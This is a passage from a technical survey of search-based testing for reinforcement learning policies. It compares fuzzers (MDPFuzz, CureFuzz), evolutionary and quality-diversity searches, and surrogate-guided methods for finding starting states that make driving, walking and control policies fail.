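Pang and colleagues tested five policies for 12 hours each, after a shorter period of random sampling. The counts are averages over three runs, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Policy | States per episode | Mutants run | Failures | Failures per 1,000 mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,476.7 | 161.7 | 46.5 |
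| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,166.7 | 88.0 | 27.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 300 | 6,602.0 | 124.0 | 18.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,542.7 | 135.7 | 0.84 |
| Coop Navi | 100 | 531,200.3 | 80.7 | 0.15 |

The failure counts are fairly similar, but the failure rates differ by a factor of about 300. The fuzzer ran far more tests on ACAS Xu and Coop Navi because those simulators are simple and fast.

The experiment didn't include random testing as a baseline. The closest substitute is the two-hour initial sample for the first CARLA policy, which produced one crash. Fuzzing the same policy produced an average of about 27 crashes every two hours. The initial sample tested fewer starts in that time because each one needed a second episode to estimate its sensitivity, but this could explain only about a twofold difference in crashes.

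Pang and colleagues measured the benefit of freshness by running the fuzzer with and without it from the same initial corpus. The version with freshness found more failures on every policy. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes in the first four hours. In the remaining eight hours, the version with freshness found another 37 crashes, while the other found almost none.

According to the paper, the version without freshness stopped because it ran out of starting states to mutate. But the published algorithm never removes an entry from the corpus, so it could not run out. The program used in the experiments presumably differed from the published algorithm.

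In plots of the fitted mixtures, the fuzzer covered a wider area with freshness than without it. This is weak evidence of better exploration, because the fuzzer used the same kind of mixture to choose which episodes to keep.

### Differences between the paper and the code

Apart from the bugs in Bipedal Walker and Coop Navi, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the original code did not match the published method, and they asked its authors why.

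| Part of the method | Published description | Code | Original authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Multiplies the factors | Caps each factor at 1 first | None reported; Mazouni and Gotlieb think it was a deliberate simplification |
| Updating the mixtures | Uses every state in the episode | Uses the first state for one mixture and 10% of the states for the other | A compromise between speed and accuracy; the mixtures can't model long sequences well |
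| Initial sample | Lasts two hours | Draws a set number of starts | They confirmed the two hours but did not explain the code |
| Settings | K = 10, τ = γ = 0.01 (in a preprint) | Different values for each task, such as K = 1 for Coop Navi | They changed the values later, for testing and debugging |
| Version without freshness | Tested on every policy | Exists only for Bipedal Walker | To get it, change one condition in the main program |

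The cap treats densities as probabilities, but a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, a number equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width 0.1 has a density of 10 there.

Capping the factors at 1 can change an episode's classification from familiar to fresh. Suppose 50 factors are 0.9 and 49 are 1.1. Their product is 0.55, so the episode is familiar. With the cap, the 49 larger factors become 1 and the product falls to 0.005, so the episode is fresh.

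In the code, the mixture for single states learns only from the first state of each episode, but the formula divides by its density at every step. A car that always starts at rest may be moving fast 50 steps later, and the mixture would give that state a very low density. Dividing by that density can produce a huge factor, which the cap reduces to 1. Freshness in the original experiments may therefore have depended mostly on the beginning of each episode.

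The missing version without freshness matters most for the original comparison. The one in the Bipedal Walker code still calculates densities but doesn't use them, and the authors' suggested change would have the same effect on the other tasks. In a test with a time limit, that version would spend as much time on densities as the version with freshness, but without the possible benefit. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues used it in the original comparison.

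### Repeating the experiments

Mazouni and Gotlieb first reran the original code on the four original environments, three times each. They fixed the bugs, restored the settings the authors confirmed, and added a version that skipped the density calculations. They left the cap in place. CARLA ran for 24 hours instead of 12 because it was slow on their machine.

The version without freshness found more failures than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, Bipedal Walker and Coop Navi, where it ran as many tests in less than six hours as MDPFuzz ran in 12. MDPFuzz found more failures on CARLA, where the simulator takes up most of the time and the density calculations add relatively little.

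The second experiment used the researchers' own versions of both fuzzers, which follow the published algorithm and have no cap. It covered seven tasks (the original four plus Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi) and added random testing as a baseline. Each method ran 5,000 tests.

The two versions of the fuzzer found similar numbers of failures on five of the seven tasks. On the other two, the version without freshness did better, with 175% more failures on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. The ACAS Xu figure is rough because that version's results varied widely over the five repeats.

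Every method ran the same number of tests, so speed can't explain these differences. One possible reason is that freshness fills the corpus with starts that are unusual but no closer to failure. Each time the fuzzer picks one of them, it loses a chance to mutate a more promising start.

On every task except CARLA, computing freshness also more than doubled the total running time, so MDPFuzz spent longer calculating densities than running the policy.

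On CARLA, MDPFuzz came out ahead in the first experiment and behind in the second. The experiments used different versions of the density formula and different budgets. Each had only three repeats, on a simulator whose randomness the tester can't fully control, so either result could be partly luck.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six tasks and tied with it on Lunar Lander. The tie surprised Mazouni and Gotlieb because their map of that task shows failures concentrated in certain regions, especially one corner, and they expected the fuzzers to move towards those regions. They did not find out why this didn't happen. The return may be a poor guide in this task. For example, a landing that burns more fuel earns a lower return without necessarily being closer to a crash.

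The Cart Pole result shows that fuzzing can help even when the corpus never grows. With the usual reward of one point per step, the version without freshness could only mutate its initial sample, yet it beat random testing. Its advantage must have come from choosing which starts to mutate and from testing close to them.

Mazouni and Gotlieb also plotted the failures on two-dimensional maps, where similar starts appear close together. On four tasks, the failures from all three methods were mixed. On CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found failures across a wide area, while those found by both fuzzers were concentrated in particular clusters. Such maps distort distances, especially when a start is described by 406 numbers, but they show no sign that freshness led to a wider variety of failures.

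Poorly chosen settings could have put MDPFuzz at a disadvantage, so Mazouni and Gotlieb varied them. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gave similar results. They had expected this, because most densities were close to zero or infinity and few fell between the thresholds. They then tried 20 combinations of K and γ. Smaller values helped slightly on some tasks, but no combination was best overall or good enough to justify the density calculations.

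They conclude that testers should leave out MDPFuzz's freshness measure and use the simpler fuzzer. The experiments support this advice for most of the tasks they tried. The results are weaker evidence on whether searching for new behaviour can help in general, because the freshness measure is unstable and may be bad at recognising it.

### CureFuzz and prediction error

CureFuzz replaces the density with a measure based on two small neural networks. He and colleagues adapted the idea from random network distillation, a method that encourages reinforcement learning programs to explore. Both networks take a state as input and return a list of numbers. The target network has fixed random weights, and the predictor network learns to give the same output as the target.

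After each episode, CureFuzz goes through the states one by one. It measures the difference between the two outputs for each state and then trains the predictor to reduce that difference. The novelty of the episode is the average:

novelty = (1/n) Σ ‖T(sᵢ) − P(sᵢ)‖²

where n is the number of states, T is the target's output and P is the predictor's. The predictor has had a lot of practice on familiar states, so its errors there are small. On unfamiliar states, the errors are usually larger.

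The target's output has to change smoothly with the state, even though it has no meaning. He and colleagues explain why in their later paper on Delta, which reuses the measure. A network with random weights gives similar outputs for similar states, so a predictor that has learned the right output for one state will be nearly right for its neighbours. If the target gave every state an unrelated random output, the predictor could only memorise them, and any state it had not seen would look equally new, even one almost identical to a state it had seen.

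This measure avoids the main problem with MDPFuzz's density because it averages over the states instead of multiplying. If every error is 10% larger, the novelty is 10% higher, however long the episode is. The measure still depends on the units, since a number with a wide range affects the networks' outputs more than one with a narrow range.

The rest of the loop resembles MDPFuzz, except that CureFuzz picks entries by energy, which combines sensitivity with other terms. CureFuzz keeps a passing mutant if its novelty exceeds a preset threshold or its return is lower than its parent's. Delta uses the corpus's average novelty as the threshold instead, so the tester doesn't have to guess a suitable value for each task.

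### How much CureFuzz found

He and colleagues tested CureFuzz on the same five policies as the original MDPFuzz study, with 12 hours of fuzzing and five repeats. They compared it with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, the tool from *Generative Model Based Testing on Decision Making Policies* (2023). G-Model uses a generative model to produce starting states and favours those that lead to new final states. They also ran CureFuzz without its novelty measure.

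| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| Bipedal Walker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |

CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz on every policy, from 46% more on ACAS Xu to more than five times as many on Bipedal Walker. G-Model beat CureFuzz only on Coop Navi.

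Part of this lead may come from speed. On ACAS Xu, MDPFuzz's own calculations took 0.231 seconds per test, while CureFuzz's took 0.005. In the original study, MDPFuzz took a total of about 0.27 seconds per ACAS Xu mutant. The computers were different, but these figures suggest that MDPFuzz spent most of its time on calculations that CureFuzz avoids.

Speed explains much less of CureFuzz's advantage on CARLA. MDPFuzz's calculations took under a second per test there, compared with about 12 seconds for each mutant in the original study. Saving all of that time would have let CureFuzz run less than 10% more tests, but it found about two and a half times as many failures with the reinforcement learning policy.

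Removing the novelty measure from CureFuzz cut the number of failures it found by 44% on Bipedal Walker and by 66% to 84% on the other policies. This is strong evidence that CureFuzz needs the measure, but weaker evidence that fuzzers in general do, because the rest of CureFuzz's design may be a poor starting point. Without novelty, it found fewer failures than MDPFuzz on four of the five policies. Its energy formula weights low returns exponentially, so without novelty to balance them, a few entries could take up most of the tests, depending on the scaling.

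The comparison also omits random testing and the fuzzer that Mazouni and Gotlieb recommend, MDPFuzz without freshness. That version found far more failures than the full MDPFuzz in their ACAS Xu tests, so beating the full MDPFuzz there doesn't show that CureFuzz would beat the simpler version.

The CureFuzz code, in soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, builds on the same MDPFuzz code in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found the bugs. He et al. presented the CureFuzz paper in April 2024, five months before the replication study appeared. Those bugs may therefore have affected the Bipedal Walker and Coop Navi results, probably for both fuzzers.

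### Counting different failures

He and colleagues also tried to count how many different kinds of failure each tool found. They divided the range of each number into equal bins to form a grid, and counted the cells that contained at least one failure. With 100 bins per number, CureFuzz's 268 failures on ACAS Xu occupied only 17 cells and MDPFuzz's 183 occupied nine, so most of the failures were close to another one.

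The size of CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz depends heavily on how fine the grid is. For the reinforcement learning policy on CARLA, with each number divided into 100 bins, CureFuzz's failures occupied 89 cells and MDPFuzz's occupied 30. With five bins, the counts were 10 and 9. CureFuzz's failures differed in detail, but on the coarse grid they covered almost the same number of regions as MDPFuzz's.

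On Coop Navi, G-Model's failures were mostly near the edges of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. He and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. However, G-Model's failures occupied more grid cells, 185 compared with 85, so the cell count doesn't support the idea that they were less varied. A tool can get a high cell count by finding many slightly different failures, even if they all have the same cause.

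### Other uses of novelty

Delta provides a second test of the novelty measure, on different tasks. When He and colleagues removed novelty from Delta's selection formula, the number of flagged starts, which includes those leading to inefficient behaviour as well as crashes, fell in all five environments. The drops ranged from 11% in Cart Pole to 46% in Acrobot. In Cart Pole, the number of occupied grid cells also fell, from 81 to 39.

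This suggests that novelty can help a search that already has another useful guide. The effect on the total number of flagged starts was much smaller than in most of the CureFuzz experiments, perhaps because Delta can also use the challenger's results to choose starts.

A fuzzer can also use novelty to save time within an episode. Mazouni and Gotlieb describe a variant of MDPFuzz by Wang and colleagues that checks each episode at fixed points and stops it if the states so far are not varied enough. It uses a model trained before fuzzing to assess the variety. Stopping early leaves time for more tests but can cause the fuzzer to miss failures. If a car follows an ordinary route for 80 steps and crashes on step 90, a fuzzer that stops the episode at step 50 will not record the crash.

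## Evolutionary search over starting states

A fuzzer makes each new starting state from a single corpus entry. Evolutionary search can also combine two starts, and its population usually has a fixed size, so starts have to compete for a place. The standard method is the genetic algorithm. Like a fuzzer, it writes each start as a list of numbers and uses mutation. It has four other parts:

- **Fitness** scores each start by how useful it is to the search.
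- **Selection** picks parents and favours the fitter starts.
- **Crossover** combines two parents into new starts, called children.
- **Replacement** decides which parents and children survive into the next generation.

### One generation on Cart Pole

Take a made-up population of four Cart Pole starts. The policy passes from all of them and earns 500 each time, so the return cannot rank them. The fitness score here is a margin that measures how close the policy came to failing:

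margin = the lowest value during the episode of min(1 − |x|/2.4, 1 − |θ|/12°)

where x is the cart's position and θ is the pole's angle. The margin is 1 if the cart stays in the middle with the pole upright, and it reaches zero at the point of failure. A lower margin counts as fitter because the tester wants failures.

| Start | Position | Velocity | Angle (degrees) | Angular velocity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
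| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.05 | −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| D | −0.60 | 0.05 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.60 |

1. Selection: the program draws two different starts at random and keeps the fitter one, a method called a tournament. It draws A and C and keeps A, then draws B and D and keeps B. Such a tournament picks A half the time and never picks C.
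2. Crossover: the program cuts both parents after the second number and swaps the ends. The children are (0.80, 0.10, 2.5, 0.03) and (−0.20, 0.28, 0.5, 0.01).
3. Mutation: the first child's velocity changes from 0.10 to 0.16, and the second child's angle from 0.5 to 0.8.
4. Fitness: the program runs the policy from both children. Suppose the margins are 0.12 and 0.65.
5. Replacement: the program ranks all six starts and keeps the four with the lowest margins, which are the first child, A, B and D.

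The first child takes its cart position from A, well to the right, and its pole angle from B, leaning to the right. The policy has to push the cart right to get it under the pole, but that moves it towards the edge of the track. Crossover helped because each parent supplied one of the two conditions that make this starting state difficult.

### Where crossover breaks

Crossover can also turn difficult starting states into easy ones. Suppose the policy struggles when the cart starts at 0.8 moving right and when it starts at −0.8 moving left. A cut between position and velocity swaps the two velocities, so the cart moves towards the middle in both new starts, which is much easier.

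In Cart Pole, every child is at least valid, because each number has its own range. In traffic, two valid layouts can produce an invalid child. Suppose one layout has car 1 at 20 metres along a lane and car 2 at 50, and another has car 1 at 48 and car 2 at 80. A child that takes car 1 from the second layout and car 2 from the first has cars at 48 and 50 metres, so they overlap.

The problem grows quickly with the number of cars. A child that takes 50 cars from each of two CARLA layouts contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of cars from different layouts. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of overlapping, independently of the others, only about 8% of children would be valid.

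The parking task has a similar problem, because a child can inherit its target slot from one parent and its parked cars from the other, and one of those cars may be in that slot. Bartlett and colleagues mutate every child after crossover and then repair it, so the repair can fix errors from either step. A tester could also split the map instead of the list of cars, taking every car west of a line from one parent and every car east of it from the other. Only cars near the line could then overlap, but the child might have a different number of cars than its parents.

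### Choosing the fitness

A low return is the simplest fitness score because the simulator already calculates the return. However, the faulty behaviour a tester is looking for sometimes earns a high return. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that ignores stop signs. The car may arrive sooner and earn more, so a search for low returns would move away from the starting states that lead to this behaviour.

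When all passing episodes earn the same return, selection cannot rank the starts that pass. At the 0.226% failure rate that Lin and colleagues measured in Cart Pole, 50 random starts have an 89% chance of all passing and earning 500, which makes every tournament a tie. If old starts win ties in the replacement step, the population never changes until a child fails. If ties are broken at random, the population drifts, and more and more of its members descend from the same few starts.

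A failing start has a far lower return than the rest, so once one appears, it wins every tournament it enters, and its descendants can soon fill the population. The search may then report many near-copies of one failure.

A closeness score, such as the margin above, can be used to distinguish between passing episodes, but designing one requires knowledge of the task. A score that suits one kind of failure may not suit another. The Cart Pole margin would be useless in Mountain Car, where the policy fails by running out of time. Closeness can also be misleading if the policy often operates safely near a limit, as a driving policy might when overtaking in a narrow lane.

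Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, uses a third kind of score, which is higher for starts where a model trained on the policy's training log predicts a higher probability of failure. The search can use this score to rank starts without running the policy, but it may also find starts where the model wrongly predicts failure.

### Searching for different behaviour

A genetic algorithm can reserve a place in its population for each kind of behaviour, so that one failure cannot displace all the others. This is called quality-diversity search, and researchers normally use it to find a varied set of good policies. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the policy fixed and searched for a varied set of starting states from which it performed badly.

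They describe each episode with two numbers, called a behaviour descriptor:

- In Lunar Lander, the descriptor is the craft's horizontal position and vertical velocity when it first touches the ground.
- In Bipedal Walker, it is the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body, both averaged over the episode.
- In Taxi, it is the number of actions the policy takes to pick up the passenger and the number it then takes to drop them off.

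Their main method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible descriptors into a grid of 50 × 50 cells. Each cell can hold one start. As *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a newcomer enters its cell only if the cell is empty or the newcomer is fitter than the occupant. For testing, fitter means a lower return. The search works as follows:

1. Run the policy from 1,000 random starts and place them in the grid.
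2. Pick starts from the grid and mutate them.
3. Run the policy from each mutant, and record its descriptor, return and verdict.
4. Apply the rule for entering a cell.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has used 5,000 tests.

Suppose the policy earns a return of 210 from one Lunar Lander starting state. A mutant of that state replaces it if it falls in the same cell and the policy earns only 150 from it. If the policy earns 240 from another mutant, but the lander touches down in a way not seen from any earlier start, that mutant gets its own cell despite the higher return. The search can therefore still progress when returns are equal, by finding mutants that fill empty cells.

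The second method, novelty search, does not use the return. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) defines novelty as the distance between a new behaviour and those already seen. Mazouni and colleagues calculated it as the average distance to the three nearest behaviours, and ran the search with a population of 100 starts for 50 generations.

They compared both methods with random testing and MDPFuzz. Each method ran 5,000 tests per task, and they repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives the number of different failing starts relative to random testing. For Lunar Lander, and for MAP-Elites in Taxi, the figures are the largest gains they report.

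| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | About the same |
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

Mazouni and colleagues recommend MAP-Elites because it beat random testing on every task, while novelty search varied widely between repeats.

The Lunar Lander result is striking because the fuzzers in Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication study only tied with random testing there. The descriptor may explain the difference, since it includes the speed at touchdown, and an unusually fast touchdown is both new behaviour and a likely crash. Novelty search would therefore move towards failures without using the return. The Taxi descriptor has no obvious link to failure, and novelty search did worse than random testing there.

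### Whether the failures were more varied

Mazouni and colleagues measured variety by counting the grid cells that contained at least one failure. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more of these cells than random testing, and novelty search filled 138% more. These gains are slightly smaller than the gains in the number of failures, so each failure was no more likely to be of a new kind than under random testing. In Bipedal Walker, neither method covered significantly more failing cells, so most of the extra failures repeated behaviour that random testing had also found.

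The cell count also favours MAP-Elites because it uses the same grid that MAP-Elites tries to fill. Mazouni and colleagues therefore added a separate measure, the distance between the final states of failing episodes. On this measure, the Lunar Lander failures of MAP-Elites and novelty search were up to 30% closer together than those of random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places but then slid into the same edge of the landscape. In Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but their final states were up to 50% further apart than those of random testing. The claim that quality-diversity search finds more varied failures thus rests mainly on one task and one of the two measures.

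The number of failures found also depends on the choice of descriptors. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs in Bipedal Walker. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, while novelty search found from about 20% fewer to 90% more. A tester has to choose the descriptors before the search, without knowing how well they will work.

All these tests fixed the random draws, so each start had one return and one cell. In a noisy environment, the same start could fall in different cells on different runs, and MAP-Elites would tend to keep starts whose returns were low by chance. If 20 equally hard starts fall in one cell and their returns have a standard deviation of 20, the one it keeps will have scored about 37 points below its true average. Rerunning the policy from the start kept in each cell would correct this, but would require extra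 tests.

### STARLA evolves episodes

Zolfagharian and colleagues developed STARLA, which evolves complete episodes (sequences of states and actions) instead of starting states. Its first population comes from running the policy from 1,500 random starts.

For crossover, STARLA picks a random point in one episode and looks for another episode that passes through a similar state. Two states count as similar if the policy's expected reward for each action is almost the same in both. STARLA then joins the beginning of one episode to the end of the other. The new episode keeps the starting state of the episode that supplied its beginning, so crossover never creates a new starting state.

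STARLA mutates an episode by picking a random step, slightly changing the state at that step, and running the policy from there. This creates a new starting state only if the random step is the first. The Cart Pole episodes averaged 124 steps, and each search ran 128 mutated episodes on average, so a search would have altered about one starting state. STARLA therefore explores what happens after the start, and almost all of its starting states are drawn at random.

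STARLA gives each episode three scores and tries to lower all of them:

- the return;
- one minus the predicted probability of failure, from a model that looks at which groups of similar states the episode visits;
- the policy's certainty, which is the average gap between the probabilities of its chosen action and its second choice.

When a policy is uncertain, a small change can make it choose a different action, so mutation is more likely to change what happens. The selection method, MOSA, always keeps the best episode on each of the three scores, then ranks the rest using all three.

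Crossover makes a child by splicing two runs, so the policy may never behave as the child does. After the search, STARLA replays each promising child from its starting state. If the policy chooses a different action from the one in the child, STARLA gives the policy the child's state as input instead of the simulator's. If the policy still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the child.

A confirmed failure may therefore depend on the policy seeing a slightly wrong state partway through. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that real sensors are noisy and that the swapped states were very similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of cases in Cart Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. But cosine distance compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, so doubling the cart's position, its speed and both pole measurements would give a state at distance zero from the original.

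Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on Cart Pole and a modified Mountain Car. They counted only two events as failures, the cart leaving the track and the car crossing the left border. In Cart Pole, a falling pole ended the episode but did not count as a failure.

| Task | Episodes run | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, first population free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
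| Cart Pole, first population counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car, first population free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car, first population counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The rows that count the first population give the fairer comparison unless someone has already run those episodes for another purpose. STARLA's search also takes time, averaging 89 minutes in Cart Pole. Zolfagharian and colleagues accept that random testing might find more failures in simple, fast simulators because it can run many more episodes.

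The policies were also weak. In random testing, the cart left the track in a third of episodes, so these results provide little evidence about policies that rarely fail. At the failure rate of Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole policy, a first population of 1,500 would contain only three or four failures, and a prediction model could learn very little from so few. STARLA adds episodes from the policy's training to help with this, but the policy may since have learned to handle those situations.

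The failures STARLA finds can still help a developer. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to tell failing episodes from passing ones, with median precision and recall of about 99% in Cart Pole. One rule describes episodes in which the cart is close to the right edge and the pole leans sharply right. By then, the policy can only push right and leave the track, so any avoidable mistake must have come earlier.

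### Tappler and colleagues evolve action sequences

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) tested policies that play Super Mario Bros. Every game begins from the same state, so they used the replay method described earlier to reach other states. The starting state of each test is the state at which the policy takes over.

They create their safety tests by running a backtracking search for a route through the level, without using the policy. They call a state on the successful route a boundary state if a wrong action there led to a dead end. In each test, the policy takes over at or near a boundary state and plays for 40 steps. It fails the test if Mario dies. They ran every test ten times.

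These starts are guaranteed to be solvable because the successful route continues past each boundary state. Solvability is not guaranteed in another of their test sets, which is made by going back a few steps and trying every combination of actions before the handover. Some combinations may put Mario in a position that no policy could survive.

The genetic algorithm instead searches for varied ways of playing well. It begins with the successful action sequence and runs for 50 generations of 50 sequences. Mutation inserts, removes, changes or appends up to 15 actions at a time. Crossover produces a quarter of the children by joining the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. The sequences need no repair because the simulator plays each one from the start, although Mario may run into a pit when the two joined parts don't fit together.

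The fitness score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 2 for new states, 1.5 for positive rewards and 1 for avoiding negative rewards such as time penalties. It therefore favours success, and the policy plays no part in the evolution. (The printed formula for new states seems to have its subtraction reversed, because it counts old states that the sequence missed.)

Tappler and colleagues then switched to the policy after 20 steps of an evolved sequence, after 40, and so on. At each switch, they compared the policy's average reward with the reward from the rest of the sequence. If the sequence's reward was higher, a better result was possible from that state.

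The three policies tested had different sets of actions. At the boundary states, the policy with the most actions failed in about 38% of tests, and the one with only two, running and jumping to the right, failed in 10%. After 80,000 training episodes, only the two-action policy ever earned more reward than the evolved sequences, and only when it took over early in the level. Across all policies, stages of training and sets of tests, the failure rate and the average reward had a correlation of −0.7, so policies that earned more reward were usually safer.

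These failure rates apply to moments that the search picked because they were dangerous, and the policy might rarely reach them in its own play. Tappler and colleagues did not compare their tests with random ones, so the results show that the policies had weaknesses but not that the search finds them efficiently.

### Rewarding failure and variety together

Bartlett and colleagues built INDAGO-Nexus from INDAGO to evolve starting states directly. It scores each start by the failure probability that INDAGO's model predicts and by its distance from the starts already chosen. The researchers call this multi-objective search. They leave many-objective search, which would add goals such as reducing the resources needed to run a test, to future work.

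A start with two scores can be better than another in one way and worse in the other. Here are four made-up starts:

| Start | Predicted failure probability | Distance from chosen starts |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 1 |
| Q | 0.90 | 5 |
| R | 0.60 | 4 |
| S | 0.40 | 6 |

Q beats R on both scores, so R drops out. None of P, Q and S beats another on both, so these three form the Pareto front. Q is the front's knee point, or best compromise, because moving from P to Q loses only 0.05 in predicted probability and gains 4 in distance, while moving from Q to S loses 0.50 and gains only 1.

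INDAGO-Nexus begins with starting states from which the policy failed during training. It evolves a population of 50 for up to 50 generations. When the Pareto front stops improving, it adds one start from the front to its chosen set and begins a new search. The new search also measures distance from that start, which pushes it toward different ones. INDAGO-Nexus runs the policy only from the final set.

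Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO-Nexus and INDAGO's genetic algorithm 50 times each on three tasks. They grouped failures into kinds by the path of the car or the robot's vertical movement. In the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 10 failures of 7 kinds, and INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures of 5 kinds. In the self-driving task, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 kinds and INDAGO found 3. In the humanoid task, each found one kind, with INDAGO-Nexus finding one failure and INDAGO finding two.

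In the parking task, choosing the knee point found fewer failures but more kinds of failure. In the self-driving task, it did not find more kinds. With NSGA-II, one of the two genetic algorithms tested, knee points gave 30 failures of 5 kinds. Choosing the start with the highest predicted failure probability from the same sort of front gave 50 failures of 6 kinds, although it took more than twice as long to find the first failure.

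INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than INDAGO, but the search for variety may not be the reason. In the parking task, INDAGO took almost the same time to find its first failure in all 50 runs, which would be surprising if that time depended on luck. INDAGO may run for a fixed time before it returns its first start, while INDAGO-Nexus can stop as soon as its front no longer improves.

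## Choosing starting states before running them

Fuzzers and most genetic algorithms run the policy from every candidate start. At 30 seconds a run, 3,000 candidates take 25 hours. A tester can avoid most of those runs by scoring the candidates first and running the policy only from the few with the highest scores. The scores can come from a surrogate, a model trained, usually on the policy's training log, to predict failures. A tester can also skip the scoring and choose starts based on a guess about what makes the task hard.

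### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Training a surrogate requires examples of failure, but a good policy rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with their humanoid policy, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting 100 falls would have taken about 11 million episodes, more than 35 times as many as were used to train the policy.

They used the training log instead, because early versions of a policy fail often. They trained a neural network to estimate f(x, θ), the probability that version θ of the policy fails from start x. Here θ records the stage of training and, for some training methods, how much random exploration the policy was doing. To test the finished policy, they set θ to its final value and followed a simple loop:

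1. Draw a batch of starts from the ordinary distribution.
2. Run the policy from the start with the highest f.
3. If it passes, draw a new batch and try again.

Using new batches guards against f being wrong about the start it ranks worst. If f were exactly right, running that start repeatedly would be the quickest way to see a failure.

The method assumes that early and late versions of the policy fail in related ways. Suppose the failure probability is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting state x and h(θ) is the weakness of policy version θ. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it supplies 1,000 times as many examples for learning g. Errors in h don't change the ranking of starting states because they scale every score equally. But if the finished policy has a weakness that earlier versions lacked, the log contains no failures caused by it.

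Uesato and colleagues tested five policies on each of two tasks. For the median driving policy, the method needed five episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the median humanoid policy, it needed 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000. So about 3% of the chosen humanoid starts led to a fall, roughly 3,000 times the ordinary rate. Total time fell by only a factor of 61 because training the predictor took 70 minutes.

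Another approach was to replay the starts that had caused failures in training, which took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid policy. One of the five policies had learned to handle every start on its list, so replaying them found no failures.

### Recovering the failure rate

When a tester picks hard starts on purpose, the share that fail no longer shows how often the policy fails in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling:

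1. Draw a start from the ordinary distribution and keep it with probability √f. Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the policy from the start. If it fails, add 1/√f to a running total.
3. After the last run, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f over many random starts. Calculating that average requires no runs.

A start with f = 0.81 has a 90% chance of being kept, and a failure from it counts as 1.11 failures. A start with f = 0.0001 has a 1% chance of being kept, and a failure from it counts as 100. This weighting corrects for the uneven selection, so the estimate is right on average even if f is inaccurate, as long as f is above zero for every start from which the policy can fail.

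The square root of f gives the lowest variance when f is exact. Keeping starts with probability f instead would need as many runs as random testing for the same precision, because starts with a low f would occasionally fail and each failure would have a very large weight.

The method needed 750 runs on the driving task to have a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate within a factor of three, while random testing needed 11,000. On the humanoid task, the method needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. The main danger is that the predictor rates a group of failing starts as safe. A short test will probably miss them, and the estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the method and using the random-testing estimate if random testing finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone.

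### INDAGO's classifier

In INDAGO, Biagiola and Tonella also train a classifier on the log, but they search for starts with a high predicted failure probability instead of picking the best of a random batch. The classifier is a small neural network that takes only the start as input.

The classifier's training data excludes the earliest episodes, when the policy acts almost at random and fails even from easy starts. Excluding more episodes makes the remaining failures more relevant but leaves fewer of them. The best classifiers were trained without the first 10% of the log for the humanoid task, the first 30% for driving and the first 50% for parking.

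Passes still far outnumber failures, so a classifier could score well by predicting a pass every time. Biagiola and Tonella prevent this by weighting each example by N / (2n), where N is the number of episodes and n is the number with the same outcome. In a log of 5,000 episodes with 100 failures, each failure has a weight of 25 and each pass about 0.51, so the two groups have equal total weight.

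They checked the classifiers on episodes held out from training. Precision is the share of flagged starts that were failures, and recall is the share of failures that the classifier flagged.

| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 25% | 12% |

Biagiola and Tonella chose precision over recall because a search needs only a few good targets and can still work if the classifier misses others. The held-out episodes came from the log with only the first 5% removed, so they include failures by fairly weak versions of the policy. The table therefore shows how well the classifier predicts failures in the log, which may differ from how well it predicts the finished policy's failures.

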